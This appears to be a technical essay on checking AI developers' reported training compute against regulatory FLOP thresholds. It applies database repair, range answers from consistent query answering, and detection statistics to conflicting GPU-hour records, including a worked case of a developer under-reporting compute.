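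Flesca and colleagues give the example of a firm's cash budget. The scanned copy shows cash sales of 100 and receivables of 120, but total receipts of 250. It also shows disbursements of 160 and a net inflow of 60, which is right only if receipts were 220. Changing 250 to 220 corrects both sums. Another repair keeps the 250 and changes three other figures. They prefer the first repair when the errors come from a machine that occasionally misreads a symbol, since a few errors are then more likely than many.

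The same reasoning applies to the three clusters once the verifier has more detail. The totals of 24, 22 and 26 million come from each cluster's usage accounts. Suppose the verifier also obtains the individual job records behind those totals, and the records add up to 24, 22 and 17 million.

| | Cluster's accounts | Sum of its job records |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 24 | 24 |
| Cluster B | 22 | 22 |
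| Cluster C | 26 | 17 |
| Sum | 72 | 63 |
| Reported total | 63 | 63 |

(All figures are in millions of GPU-hours.)

The cluster totals do not add up to the reported total, and cluster C's total does not match C's job records. C's total is the only figure involved in both mismatches. Changing it from 26 to 17 million resolves both, and no other single change does. The correction that changes the fewest figures therefore supports the developer's report.

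Flesca and colleagues also consider a weaker test, which a repair passes if changing only some of the same figures would not have made the records agree. Four repairs pass when each cluster's job records count as one figure.

| Repair | Figures changed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower C's total to 17 | 1 | 63 |
| Raise C's job records to 26 and the reported total to 72 | 2 | 72 |
| Raise C's job records to 26; lower A's total and job records to 15 | 3 | 63 |
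| Raise C's job records to 26; lower B's total and job records to 13 | 3 | 63 |

The last two repairs look far-fetched because they require A's or B's accounts and job records to be wrong by exactly the same amount. The repair that raises the total to 72 million is much more plausible. Cluster C's scheduler might have lost records of 9 million GPU-hours, and the developer might have calculated its reported total by adding up the job records. The lost records would then have made both figures wrong. The reported total matches the job records exactly, as one would expect if the developer calculated it that way.

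Counting changes assumes that the figures are independent, so it goes wrong when one figure is derived from another. The verifier can check for this by asking how the developer calculated its total. If the developer used the job records, the total's agreement with them isn't evidence that either is correct, and the verifier still has to choose between C's accounts and C's job records. That choice determines whether the model falls above or below the 10^26 threshold.

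Flesca and colleagues recommend the weaker test when nobody knows how the errors arose. A verifier often won't know, so it should list all four repairs even if it investigates the smallest first.

Some errors also affect thousands of records at once. Suppose cluster A's job log recorded server-hours instead of GPU-hours, with eight GPUs to a server. Its records would add up to 3 million, and the true correction would multiply each record by eight. The repair with the fewest changes would add the missing 21 million GPU-hours to a single job. A capacity limit on each job would rule that out, but the method might then lower A's total and the reported total, which takes only two changes. The verifier can avoid this by allowing "multiply all of this cluster's records by eight" as a possible correction and counting it as one change.

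The published work on repair uses other data, such as scanned budgets, census forms and network measurements, so the three-cluster example is only an illustration. Choosing the repair with the fewest changes also gives no protection against someone who falsifies records so that the smallest repair is the wrong one.

### Writing the search as an integer program

With seven figures, a person can find the smallest repair by hand, but a real audit might have dozens of clusters and hundreds of thousands of job records. *DART* (Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues, 2006) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Commercial and free solvers for these problems have existed for decades.

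The program for the example uses seven figures. Figure 1 is the reported total, figures 2 to 4 are the totals for A, B and C, and figures 5 to 7 are the sums of their job records. Each figure has three variables: z is the repaired value, y is the change from the original, and δ is 1 if the figure changes and 0 if it stays the same.

```
minimise     δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅ + δ₆ + δ₇

subject to   z₁ = z₂ + z₃ + z₄
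             z₂ = z₅,       z₃ = z₆,       z₄ = z₇

             y₁ = z₁ − 63
             y₂ = z₂ − 24,  y₃ = z₃ − 22,  y₄ = z₄ − 26
             y₅ = z₅ − 24,  y₆ = z₆ − 22,  y₇ = z₇ − 17

             −M·δᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ M·δᵢ             for every i
             zᵢ ≥ 0,  δᵢ = 0 or 1          for every i
```

The first two lines of conditions are the sum rules. The next three define the changes. The line with M connects each change to its switch. If δ is 0, y must be 0, so the figure can't change. If δ is 1, the figure can change by up to M, a number chosen to be larger than any correction the repair could need. Minimising the sum of the switches therefore minimises the number of changed figures. The solver returns δ₄ = 1, y₄ = −9 and z₄ = 17, with every other figure unchanged.

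M should be at least as large as the combined capacity of the clusters. If M were 5 million, the program could not lower C's total by 9 million. The smallest repair it could find would take three changes, such as changing C's total to 21 million, C's job records to 21 million and the reported total to 67 million. All the sums would then be correct, and the verifier would have no sign that a simpler repair existed.

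A capacity rule adds one line for each cluster. The verifier can also replace each sum of job records with the separate records, giving each its own z, y and δ. This makes the program much longer but keeps its form the same.

The method works only for rules that Fazzinga and colleagues call "steady". A rule is steady if the method cannot change the fields that determine which records go into a sum. "Add up all jobs on cluster C" is steady because the cluster's name stays fixed. "Add up all jobs with more than 1,000 chips" is not steady if the number of chips might be wrong, because correcting it could move a job into or out of the sum.

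The program treats labels as fixed, so it can't correct mislabelled training. Suppose engineers labelled 9 million GPU-hours of the model's training on C with the name of a different project. The labels should be changed, but the program would instead lower C's total to 17 million, which would make a report that was 9 million GPU-hours too low appear correct. The verifier therefore has to check the labels separately before relying on the sums.

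DART proposes that a person confirm each suggested change against the original document. This saves labour because the operator in the cash-budget example has to look at only one figure instead of the whole table. A verifier could use the result in the same way and ask first for the documents behind C's accounts.

Some rules are only expectations. For example, a run's utilisation may be outside the usual range and still be correct. *Preferred database repairs under aggregate constraints* (Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi, 2007) divides the rules into strong ones, which every repair must satisfy, and weak ones, which it should satisfy as far as possible. Sums and capacity limits would be strong rules, and typical ranges would be weak ones. A repair could then leave an unusual but correct figure unchanged.

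### How hard the search can become

Flesca and colleagues proved that deciding whether any repair exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed repair quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking that a given repair is the smallest possible is coNP-complete, which is similarly hard. Deciding whether a fact holds in every repair is at least as hard. If the usual assumptions about these complexity classes are right, it is harder under the weaker test than under the fewest-changes test. Fazzinga and colleagues note that limiting the rules to steady ones does not make any of these problems easier in the worst case.

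Job records should add up to the cluster totals, and the cluster totals should add up to the reported total. If the job records respect the capacity limits, a repair always exists, because the verifier can keep the job records and recalculate every total above them.

Finding the smallest set of corrections can still be hard. Each cluster whose accounts disagree with its job records gives the verifier two candidate figures, and changing either one counts as one correction. The verifier must then determine whether some choice of figures, one per cluster, adds up to the reported total. Three such clusters give eight combinations, and 30 give about a billion. Finding a combination that matches the total is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

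These results describe the worst case, which the proofs for general aggregate constraints construct by encoding logic circuits in the database. An audit with 30 clusters is small by the standards of modern solvers. Flesca, Furfaro and Parisi (2010), in *Querying and repairing inconsistent numerical databases*, tested a method for computing repairs in several real-life applications and found it effective. *Analyzing Deviations from Monotonic Trends* (2025) studied repair for rules that a total or average should keep rising or keep falling, and its algorithms ran efficiently on real and synthetic data.

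### Spreading the correction over all the figures

Counting changes ignores their size, so lowering a cluster total by 9 million GPU-hours counts the same as lowering it by nine. *The complexity and approximation of fixing numerical attributes in databases under integrity constraints* (Bertossi, Bravo and colleagues, 2008) defines the least-squares repair as the one with the lowest weighted sum of squared differences between each figure's old and new values.

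Suppose the verifier has no job records, only the reported total and the three cluster totals, and the gap is 9 million GPU-hours. Closing it by changing one figure gives a sum of squared changes of 9², or 81, with changes measured in millions. Changing each of the four figures by 2.25 million gives 4 × 2.25², or 20.25, the lowest possible sum when all the weights are equal. The reported total then rises to 65.25 million, and the cluster totals fall to 21.75 million for A, 19.75 million for B and 23.75 million for C.

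Other measures of distance give other answers from the same four figures.

| What the repair minimises | Result, in millions of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Number of figures changed | A four-way tie: total 72, or A 15, or B 13, or C 17 |
| Sum of the changes, ignoring their direction | A tie between every way of dividing the 9 million |
| Sum of the squared changes | A 21.75, B 19.75, C 23.75, total 65.25 |

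All three rows use the same records, so the answers differ only because of the choice of distance. *Distance Semantics for Database Repair*, by Arieli, Denecker and Bruynooghe, describes several approaches to repair in one framework based on distance functions. A verifier who chooses a distance is making an assumption about how the error arose. Minimizing the number of changes suits a single large mistake, such as a missing file, while minimizing the sum of squared changes suits many small measurement errors.

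The least-squares answer fits poorly with the kinds of mistake described so far. A duplicated bill or a lost log would leave three of the four figures exactly right, but the least-squares repair changes all four, and its total of 65.25 million matches none of the recorded figures.

Adding the job records does not fix this. If each cluster's job records count as one figure, the least-squares repair gives 23.1 for A, 21.1 for B, 20.6 for C and a total of 64.8. It changes the figures for A and B even though their accounts and job records agreed. If each job record counts separately, the result is worse, because a change spread over thousands of records adds very little to the sum of squares. With 10,000 jobs on cluster C, the repair would add roughly 675 GPU-hours to each job and give almost the same totals as it would without the job records.

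Bertossi and colleagues also considered measuring distance by the number of digits changed or added, as editors of typed data sometimes do. This produces far too many candidate repairs. If a field contains 150 and the rule requires at least 200, the least-squares repair is 200, but changing or adding one digit can give more than 40 valid numbers, including 250, 350 and 1,050.

### Products and approximations

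Bertossi and colleagues proved that whether a repair exists is undecidable when the rules about sums are complex enough, meaning that no program can answer the question for every database and every set of rules. The proof starts from equations in whole numbers that no general method can solve. It requires the rules to vary along with the data, and the question is decidable for any fixed set of rules.

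Flesca and colleagues trace the difficulty to rules that multiply two correctable fields. Rules that only add fields avoid it, but a job's GPU-hours are its chip count multiplied by its running time, and either field could be wrong. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP brings in another uncertain factor, utilisation. In a real audit, chip counts and running times have upper limits, so a program could in principle try every combination, but the mixed-integer program above would no longer work because it allows only sums. The simplest solution is to treat each job's GPU-hours as one figure and correct that figure before converting it to FLOP.

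Bertossi and colleagues also looked for fast methods that come close to the smallest repair. Their main positive result covers "local" rules, which forbid certain combinations of values and for which correcting one record never makes another record break a rule. A ceiling on the running time of a single job is an example. The method lists every violation and the small corrections that would fix each one, then chooses a set of corrections that fixes them all with little total change. That total is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible, however large the database is.

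This guarantee does not extend to the sum rules. Lowering C's total to match its job records can break the rule for the reported total if that rule held before. The least-squares repair is easy when the only rules are sums. If the figures can be fractional, it only requires solving a set of linear equations, and capacity limits make it slightly harder.

### Weighting by measurement error

Some figures are more trustworthy than others, and the weights in the least-squares formula can reflect this. Bertossi and colleagues give the example of a computer network in which a type 0 link can carry at most 1,000 units of traffic and a type 1 link can carry 1,500. One record shows 1,100 units on a type 0 link. A repair can either lower the traffic by 100 units or change the type from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the squared changes are 10,000 and 1, so the least-squares repair changes the type. Bertossi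 and colleagues give traffic a weight of 0.00001, which reduces its term to 0.1, so the repair lowers the traffic instead.

They suggest choosing weights by the importance of each field, the spread of the data or the scale of measurement. For compute records, a natural choice is the expected measurement error. The usual rule in statistics is to divide 1 by the square of each figure's typical error, so that a figure with three times the error gets one-ninth of the weight. When the only rule is that the cluster totals add up to the reported total, the size of each correction is then:

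**change to a figure = gap × (its typical error)² ÷ sum of all the squared errors**

The definition from Bertossi and colleagues gives each column of a table one weight, so a verifier who wants to trust cluster A more than cluster C has to extend it slightly. Bertossi and colleagues also assume that errors in different fields are independent, and the formula relies on the same assumption. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, A and B used the same faulty accounting script.

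| Typical error assumed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four figures | 21.75 | 19.75 | 23.75 | 65.25 |
| The same percentage of each figure | 23.09 | 21.24 | 24.93 | 69.26 |
| 3 million for the reported total, 1 million for each cluster | 23.25 | 21.25 | 25.25 | 69.75 |
| 4 million for the reported total, 1 million for each cluster | 23.53 | 21.53 | 25.53 | 70.58 |
| 3 million for cluster C, 1 million for the other figures | 23.25 | 21.25 | 19.25 | 63.75 |

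Raising the assumed error of the reported total from 3 million to 4 million GPU-hours moves the model from just below the 10^26 threshold (70.2 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation) to just above it. A verifier could get either result by choosing the error sizes after seeing the figures, so it should set them beforehand, preferably based on how closely the same clusters' accounts matched their bills in earlier periods.

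The error sizes also show whether it makes sense to spread the gap across all four figures. If each figure has a typical error of 1 million GPU-hours and the errors are independent, the typical gap between the reported total and the sum of the clusters is 2 million. A gap of 9 million is 4.5 times that, and normally distributed errors would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits. The verifier should then look for one large mistake instead of adjusting all four figures.

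## What can be concluded whichever correction is right

A verifier who can't tell which of several corrections is right can still rely on anything that holds under all of them. If every plausible correction puts a model above a legal threshold, the verifier can conclude that the developer has crossed it without knowing which record was wrong. Database researchers call this approach consistent query answering.

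### Consistent answers and range answers

An answer to a database query, such as "Who owned job 48211?", is consistent if the query returns it on every repair. If two records for that job have the same owner but different chip counts, the owner's name is a consistent answer, but neither chip count is.

Data cleaning, the more common approach, produces one corrected database and uses it for every query. Dixit and Kolaitis (2021) point out in *Consistent Answers of Aggregation Queries using SAT Solvers* that a different repair of the same data might give a different answer.

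Sums rarely have a consistent answer, because every repair would have to give the same sum. *Scalar aggregation in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and colleagues, 2003) therefore uses a range answer, the lowest and highest values across all repairs. Dixit and Kolaitis give the example of a bank customer with two accounts. One holds 1,000, and the other has two conflicting records, with balances of 1,200 and −100. The customer's total is either 2,200 or 900, so the range answer is 900 to 2,200. The range alone doesn't show that no repair gives a total in between.

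Bertossi and colleagues also studied queries about whether a sum is above a fixed number. Checking any compute threshold involves a query of this kind. The answer is "yes" if the lower end of the range is above the threshold and "no" if the upper end is at or below it. If the threshold lies inside the range, the question stays open.

### The three clusters without C's job records

Suppose that cluster C's job records have been lost. The accounts for clusters A and B still match their job records, at 24 and 22 million GPU-hours. C's accounts show 26 million, which brings the sum to 72 million, but the developer reported a total of 63 million. Two corrections would remove the discrepancy by changing only one figure. Either the reported total should be 72 million, or C's figure should be 17 million.

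| Repair | Total for the model | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the reported total from 63 to 72 million | 72 million GPU-hours | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| Lower C's total from 26 to 17 million | 63 million GPU-hours | 9.0 × 10^25 |

Lowering the total for cluster A or B would take two changes, because that cluster's job records would also have to change. The answer for the model is therefore a range of 63 to 72 million GPU-hours, or 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

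The run exceeds 10^25 FLOP under both repairs, so "yes" is the consistent answer for that threshold, and the EU's duty to notify applies whichever record is wrong. The run exceeds 10^26 under only one repair, so there is no consistent answer for that threshold. A verifier using software could misread this second case, because the usual formal definition returns "no" whenever a statement is false in at least one repair. The software would return "no" when asked whether the run exceeded 10^26, and also when asked whether it stayed at or below 10^26. The verifier needs both results to see that the question is open.

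These answers depend on which repairs the verifier allows. The weaker test of Flesca and colleagues allows two more: one lowers A's accounts and job records to 15 million, and the other lowers B's to 13 million. The model's range is still 63 to 72 million, but A's total, which was exactly 24 million in both one-change repairs, now ranges from 15 to 24 million. The least-squares repair, with equal weights on the six figures, instead gives a single total of 66 million and a definite "no" for the 10^26 threshold, but that certainty comes only from the choice of distance.

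The range also covers some cases in which both the reported total and C's accounts are wrong. If the reported total was 4 million too low and C's accounts were 5 million too high, the true total would be 67 million. The range does not cover work that none of the figures include, such as training on a fourth cluster.

### Which extra record would settle the question

A backup of C's job log would be the obvious record to ask for. If its entries add up to 26 million GPU-hours, raising the reported total is the only single correction that still works. If they add up to 17 million, lowering C's total is the only one that does, though this result is weaker evidence if the developer calculated its report from the same log. A bill for C from a cloud company unrelated to the developer would avoid that problem.

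A third figure may also fail to narrow the range. If the backup shows 21 million, it matches neither correction, so at least two of the three figures must be wrong. The total could then be 63, 67 or 72 million, a range as wide as before.

The verifier may not need C's full total to show that the run exceeded the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the threshold corresponds to 70.2 million GPU-hours. A and B together supplied 46 million, so the run exceeded the threshold if C supplied more than 24.2 million. An incomplete backup would be enough if the surviving entries add up to more than that.

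The size of the cluster might settle the question without any log. If C had 10,000 chips and worked on the model for 90 days, it could have supplied at most 21.6 million GPU-hours. C's accounts would then have to be wrong, and the only single change that could correct them would lower C's total to 17 million.

### Calculating a range without listing every repair

The three-cluster example has two repairs, but a log in which 100 jobs each have two conflicting records has 2^100 repairs, or about 10^30, too many for any computer to go through. A simple sum doesn't require going through them all, as a log with two such jobs shows.

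| Job | Chips | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48211, first record | 4,096 | 240 | 983,040 |
| 48211, second record | 2,048 | 240 | 491,520 |
| 48377, first record | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 |
| 48377, second record | 4,096 | 27 | 110,592 |

Each repair keeps one record per job. Adding the smaller figure for each job gives the lower end of the range, 602,112 GPU-hours, and adding the larger ones gives the upper end, 1,105,920. An ordinary database query can do both at once:

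```
SELECT SUM(low), SUM(high)
FROM (SELECT job_id,
             MIN(gpu_hours) AS low,
             MAX(gpu_hours) AS high
      FROM jobs
      GROUP BY job_id) AS per_job
```

This technique is called query rewriting. The verifier replaces the original query ("what do the jobs add up to?") with one that runs directly on the inconsistent log and returns the range. The technique needs no special software and leaves the evidence unchanged.

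According to Dixit and Kolaitis's summary, Arenas and colleagues showed in 2003 that the range is easy to calculate for sums, averages, minimums, maximums and row counts if the table has at most one rule such as "each job has one record". With two such rules, all of these can become NP-hard. Counting distinct values can be hard even with one rule. For example, to find the smallest number of teams that could have used a cluster, a program has to choose the owners of all the disputed jobs together.

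Questions that combine several tables need more care. *Computing Range Consistent Answers to Aggregation Queries via Rewriting* (Amezian El Khalfioui and Wijsen, 2024) gives the example of a car dealer, Smith, whom one record places in Boston and another in New York. The query asks how many cars are in stock in Smith's town. The records show 35 or 40 cars of one model and 35 of another in Boston, and 95 or 96 cars in New York. The lowest possible total is 70, from a repair that places Smith in Boston and keeps the smaller stock figure, and the highest is 96, from one that places Smith in New York and keeps the larger figure. A query for one model's GPU-hours has the same structure if the records disagree about which project a job belonged to.

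Amezian El Khalfioui and Wijsen found a test for whether a query can be rewritten to compute the lower end of such a range. It covers queries that use each table only once, and totals that behave like a sum of non-negative numbers. Its running time grows with the square of the query's length, and if rewriting is possible, it also produces the new query. They then studied the upper end in *Computing consistent least upper bounds in aggregate logic* (2026).

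They also found that the query rewriting in ConQuer, an earlier system, can give wrong ranges for sums that include negative numbers. GPU-hours are never negative, but cloud bills often contain credits and refunds, so a verifier using this method should handle those separately.

Company data is often stored in a star schema, which has a central table of events surrounded by tables that describe them. An audit database could have jobs in the centre and clusters, chip types, owners and dates around them. *A Chase-based Approach to Consistent Answers of Analytic Queries in Star Schemas* (Laurent and Spyratos, 2025) gives algorithms for this layout whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. The algorithms also handle missing values. Each condition in the query must concern a single column, such as "cluster is C" or "year is 2026", and in a few cases the result is only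 an approximation. The paper also defines a repair more narrowly, requiring it to keep every fact that isn't in doubt under the rules, so its ranges may differ from those of other systems.

*Rewriting Consistent Answers on Annotated Data* (2024) extends rewriting to records that carry extra information, such as the number of copies of each record. This could be useful for logs that someone has exported more than once.

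### Questions that need a solver

*Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) summarises Paraschos Koutris and Jef Wijsen's classification of yes-or-no queries that use each table once. A verifier can rewrite some of these queries. Others have no rewriting, but a fast program can still answer them. The rest are coNP-complete.

Similar queries can fall into different groups. "Did any job run on a cluster that has a listed operator?" is easy to rewrite, because the jobs table refers to each cluster by the name that identifies it in the clusters table. "Does any job name the same project as an invoice line?" is coNP-complete if both tables contain conflicting records. To find a repair in which no job matches an invoice line, a program has to choose the projects for all the jobs and invoice lines together.

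This classification is based only on how the work grows with the data for a fixed query. Hannula shows that the problem can be much harder when the query grows too, even if every query has a rewriting. For a chain of k tables, each pointing to the next, running the rewritten query naively takes up to n^k steps, where n is the number of records. With a million records and four tables, that is up to 10^24 steps. Hannula's alternative removes dead ends one table at a time and needs only about a million steps. Audit questions usually involve few tables, so this should seldom be a serious obstacle.

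Asking for a sum can also make an easy query hard. Dixit and Kolaitis prove this with the maximum-cut problem, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They give every point two conflicting records, one red and one blue, so a repair gives each point one colour. Each link adds 1 to the sum if its ends have different colours. The upper end of the range is then the size of the largest cut, which is NP-hard to find.

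Their system, AggCAvSAT, passes such problems to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Each record gets a variable that is true if the repair keeps the record. For job 48211, the conditions are:

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep the first record or the second | Must hold |
| Do not keep both | Must hold |
| Leave out the first record | Optional, weight 983,040 |
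| Leave out the second record | Optional, weight 491,520 |

The solver meets the compulsory conditions and as much of the optional weight as it can, so it leaves out the first record. The unmet weight, 491,520, is the lowest possible number of GPU-hours for the job. Meeting as little of the optional weight as possible gives the highest possible number.

Dixit and Kolaitis tested AggCAvSAT on a computer with 8 GB of memory, using TPC-H, a standard set of artificial business data to which they added errors.

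| Queries | Rows in each repair | Rows in conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine single totals | 8 million | 10% | Faster than ConQuer on seven of the eight queries that both could answer |
| The same nine | 8 million | 5% to 35% | Under 10 seconds for all but one |
| Six sets of totals by group | 8 million | 10% | Under 10 seconds for five; over 15 minutes for the sixth |

ConQuer took just over two minutes to answer the slowest query, in which some groups contained over 3 million rows. AggCAvSAT also slowed down when more than 30% of the rows were in conflict or when more than 15 records were candidates for the same place. An honest developer's job log should stay below both thresholds, and with a few hundred thousand entries it would be much smaller than the test data.

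AggCAvSAT can't handle the three-cluster example directly, because it repairs data by deleting rows, and making the cluster totals add up to the reported total requires changing numbers. The integer program described earlier can find the range. The first run finds the smallest number of changes, which is one. The verifier then adds the condition that exactly one figure changes and runs the program twice more to find the lowest and highest possible reported totals, which are 63 million and 72 million.

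### Adding the uncertainty about utilisation

The range of 63 to 72 million GPU-hours reflects uncertainty about which record is wrong. Utilisation is also uncertain. Suppose the verifier is confident that the true utilisation was within 15% of the stated 40%, or between 34% and 46%.

| Repair | 34% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 46% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 63 million GPU-hours | 7.6 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
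| Total of 72 million GPU-hours | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.18 × 10^26 |

The combined interval, from the smallest entry to the largest, is 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP. The run is still clearly above 10^25 FLOP. Even with the lower total, it would fall below that threshold only if utilisation were under 4.5%.

In both rows, it remains unclear whether compute passed the 10^26 threshold, so identifying which record is wrong would not be enough to settle the question. A better measurement of utilisation might be, because the two corrections disagree about the threshold only if utilisation was between 39% and 44.6%. A verifier should therefore start by measuring utilisation if that is easier than recovering C's logs.

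Treating both uncertainties as random errors and combining them with the usual square-root formula would be a mistake. It would give 67.5 million GPU-hours with an error of about 16%, or 8.0 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. This range leaves out some possible values at both ends of the interval above, and its midpoint is a total that neither repair supports.

The table assumes that the utilisation figure does not depend on the disputed hours. If the developer calculated it from the model's design and those hours, the hours cancel and both corrections give the same FLOP count. The combined interval would then have to come from the uncertainty in the design estimate.

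### Are ranges too wide to use?

People often object that a range allows for the worst case in every conflict at once. Suppose 1,000 jobs each have two records that differ by 10,000 GPU-hours. The range for the total is then 10 million GPU-hours wide. But if each record were equally likely to be right and the errors were unrelated, the true total would fall within a band only about 0.6 million GPU-hours wide 95% of the time.

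The objection is good if the conflicts are scattered clerical mistakes, but much weaker if they have a common cause, such as a script that halved every chip count, because the true total may then be at one end of the range. A verifier should look for a pattern in the conflicts before replacing the range with a narrower statistical estimate.

One alternative is to calculate the share of repairs in which an answer holds. Efficient approximations already existed for fixed queries when the only rules are keys, such as one record per job. *Combined Approximations for Uniform Operational Consistent Query Answering* (Calautti, Livshits and Schneider, 2025) extended them to cases where the query is part of the input. Bertossi and colleagues also consider a majority rule, which accepts an answer that holds in more than half of the repairs.

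Neither test helps much with the three clusters. The run exceeds 10^26 in one of the two corrections that make only one change (50%), but in only one of the four that pass the weaker test (25%). Under the majority rule, the weaker test would clear the developer because it includes the two least plausible corrections, which lower A's or B's figures. These percentages are shares of the possible corrections and shouldn't be read as probabilities.

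A better way to narrow the range is to use what the verifier knows about the records. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2009) presents a method that lets a user say how conflicts should be resolved and keeps only the preferred repairs. *Priority-Based Conflict Resolution in Inconsistent Relational Databases* sets out conditions that any such method should meet. Preferred repairs must be a subset of the ordinary ones, so a preference can never widen a range. If the user has stated every possible preference, exactly one repair should remain. *Unambiguous Prioritized Repairing of Databases* (2016) studies how to check whether a given set of priorities leaves only one repair.

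| Preference | Repairs left | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raise the reported total; lower C's total | 63 to 72 million |
| An unrelated cloud company's bill for C over the developer's spreadsheet | Raise the reported total | 72 million |
| An independently audited total over C's own accounts | Lower C's total | 63 million |
| A's job records over B's | Raise the reported total; lower C's total | 63 to 72 million |

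The last preference has no effect because neither remaining repair changes A's or B's job records. A preference is useful only if it concerns the records that these repairs would change, which here are the reported total and C's accounts.

Preferences answer the objection well when the verifier has an outside reason for them, such as a record that the developer could not have altered. Without such a reason, choosing a preference amounts to choosing the result, so the verifier should keep the full range. Even a trustworthy record may measure something slightly different from the compute used for the model. For example, a cloud bill for reserved chips includes hours when the chips were idle or working on other models. If C's 26 million GPU-hours come from such a bill, they are only an upper limit on what C used for this model, and the total could still be 63 million.

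## What a deliberately false report does to these methods

Repair and range answers come from research on honest mistakes, such as misread digits and duplicate rows. A developer who wants a lower total can choose which figures to falsify, and may know how the verifier will check them. These methods can then return a wrong total, sometimes without indicating any uncertainty.

### The smallest correction assumes an accident

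In the fullest version of the three-cluster example, C's accounts show 26 million GPU-hours, its job records add up to 17 million, and the developer reported a total of 63 million. At least two histories would produce these figures.

| | Slip in the accounts | Omitted job records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Someone entered 26 million for C instead of 17 million | The developer left out 9 million GPU-hours of jobs and calculated its total from the rest |
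| True total | 63 | 72 |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 63 | 63 |
| Least-squares repair | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Range under the weaker test | 63 to 72 | 63 to 72 |

(All totals are in millions of GPU-hours.)

The verifier sees the same figures after an honest slip as after a deliberate omission, so a method that uses only those figures must give the same answer in both cases. Changing the fewest figures gives the right total after a slip, but wrongly clears the developer after an omission. The range contains the true total in both cases, but doesn't show whether that total is above the 10^26 threshold.

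If errors are independent and each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error in one given figure alone is 99 times as likely as errors in a given pair alone. Two accidental errors would also have to be the same size to fit the records. This reasoning fails for an omission, because a single omission lowers both figures.

Flesca and colleagues state that their framework assumes errors come from acquiring or measuring the data, so a repair never adds a missing record. A verifier can't rule out missing job records, because the developer may have withheld some.

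*A Formal Framework For Probabilistic Unclean Databases* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, the smallest repair is also the most likely original database. In its model, noise adds false records to a correct database, and a repair deletes records. Each record has a weight, the logarithm of this ratio:

**chance that the record is genuine ÷ chance that no such record existed and noise produced it**

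Deleting the least total weight gives the most likely original if the ratio is at least 1 for every record and the database's rules are strict enough. The theorem doesn't cover the omission at cluster C, because deleting records can't restore the ones missing from the false log.

### False records that agree with each other

Suppose the developer also controls C's accounts and lowers them to 17 million GPU-hours. The three cluster totals now add up to 63 million, and every total matches its job records. When a database breaks no rules, its only repair is the database itself, so the range contains a single consistent answer, 63 million. The verifier would conclude that the model stayed below 10^26 FLOP, although the true total is still 72 million GPU-hours.

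Comparing the hardware estimate with the estimate from the model's design has the same weakness if the developer supplies the inputs for both. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". They expect under-reporting to become harder as a regulator compares more estimates, but say that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

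Perfect agreement isn't much of a warning sign either, because an honest total calculated from the job records also matches them exactly.

Contradictory records can help a dishonest developer too. If the verifier can't rule out even one false low figure, the records no longer give a consistent "yes" to whether a model crossed a threshold. If the verifier then drops the matter, the developer gains from the contradiction. The verifier can remove this advantage by keeping the question open until the developer explains the contradiction.

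### Hiding a shortfall inside measurement error

A verifier with its own estimate of the compute used can catch some false reports even when the developer's records match the report. How many it catches depends on the error in that estimate.

The missing 9 million GPU-hours come to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Suppose the verifier's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10% of the true total. The verifier raises an alarm if its estimate exceeds the reported total by more than a set amount, the alarm line. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm line is 1.645 standard errors, because a normally distributed error is larger than that 5% of the time.

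```
alarm line           = 1.645 × 1.0 × 10^25    = 1.645 × 10^25 FLOP
average excess       = the shortfall          = 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP
distance to the line = 1.645 − 1.28           = 0.365 standard errors
chance of detection  = P(Z > 0.365)           = 36%
```

Here Z is a normally distributed error measured in standard errors. On average the estimate exceeds the report by less than the alarm line, so the verifier catches the shortfall only when its error pushes the estimate up far enough. A false-alarm rate of 1% would reduce the chance of detection to 15%.

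The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, aims for a 90% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, according to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021). A shortfall must be at least 2.93 times the standard error to be detected at that standard. With a standard error of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the smallest such shortfall is about 21 million GPU-hours. To catch a shortfall of 9 million GPU-hours 90% of the time, the verifier would need to reduce its standard error to about 4% of the total.

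Measuring the run in parts can reduce the error. Suppose the verifier divides it into twelve equal periods and estimates each with a 10% error, or about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel:

```
error in the total   = √12 × 8.3 × 10^23      = 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP
shortfall ÷ error    = 1.28 × 10^25 ÷ 2.9 × 10^24 = 4.4
chance of detection  = P(Z > 1.645 − 4.4)     = 99.7%
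```

If all twelve errors come from the same calibration bias, they add up in full. The error in the total is 12 × 8.3 × 10^23, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance of detection falls back to 36%.

| Error in each of the twelve estimates | Error in the total | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 99.7% |
| 10% independent and a 5% shared bias | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 72% |
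| 10% shared bias | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 36% |

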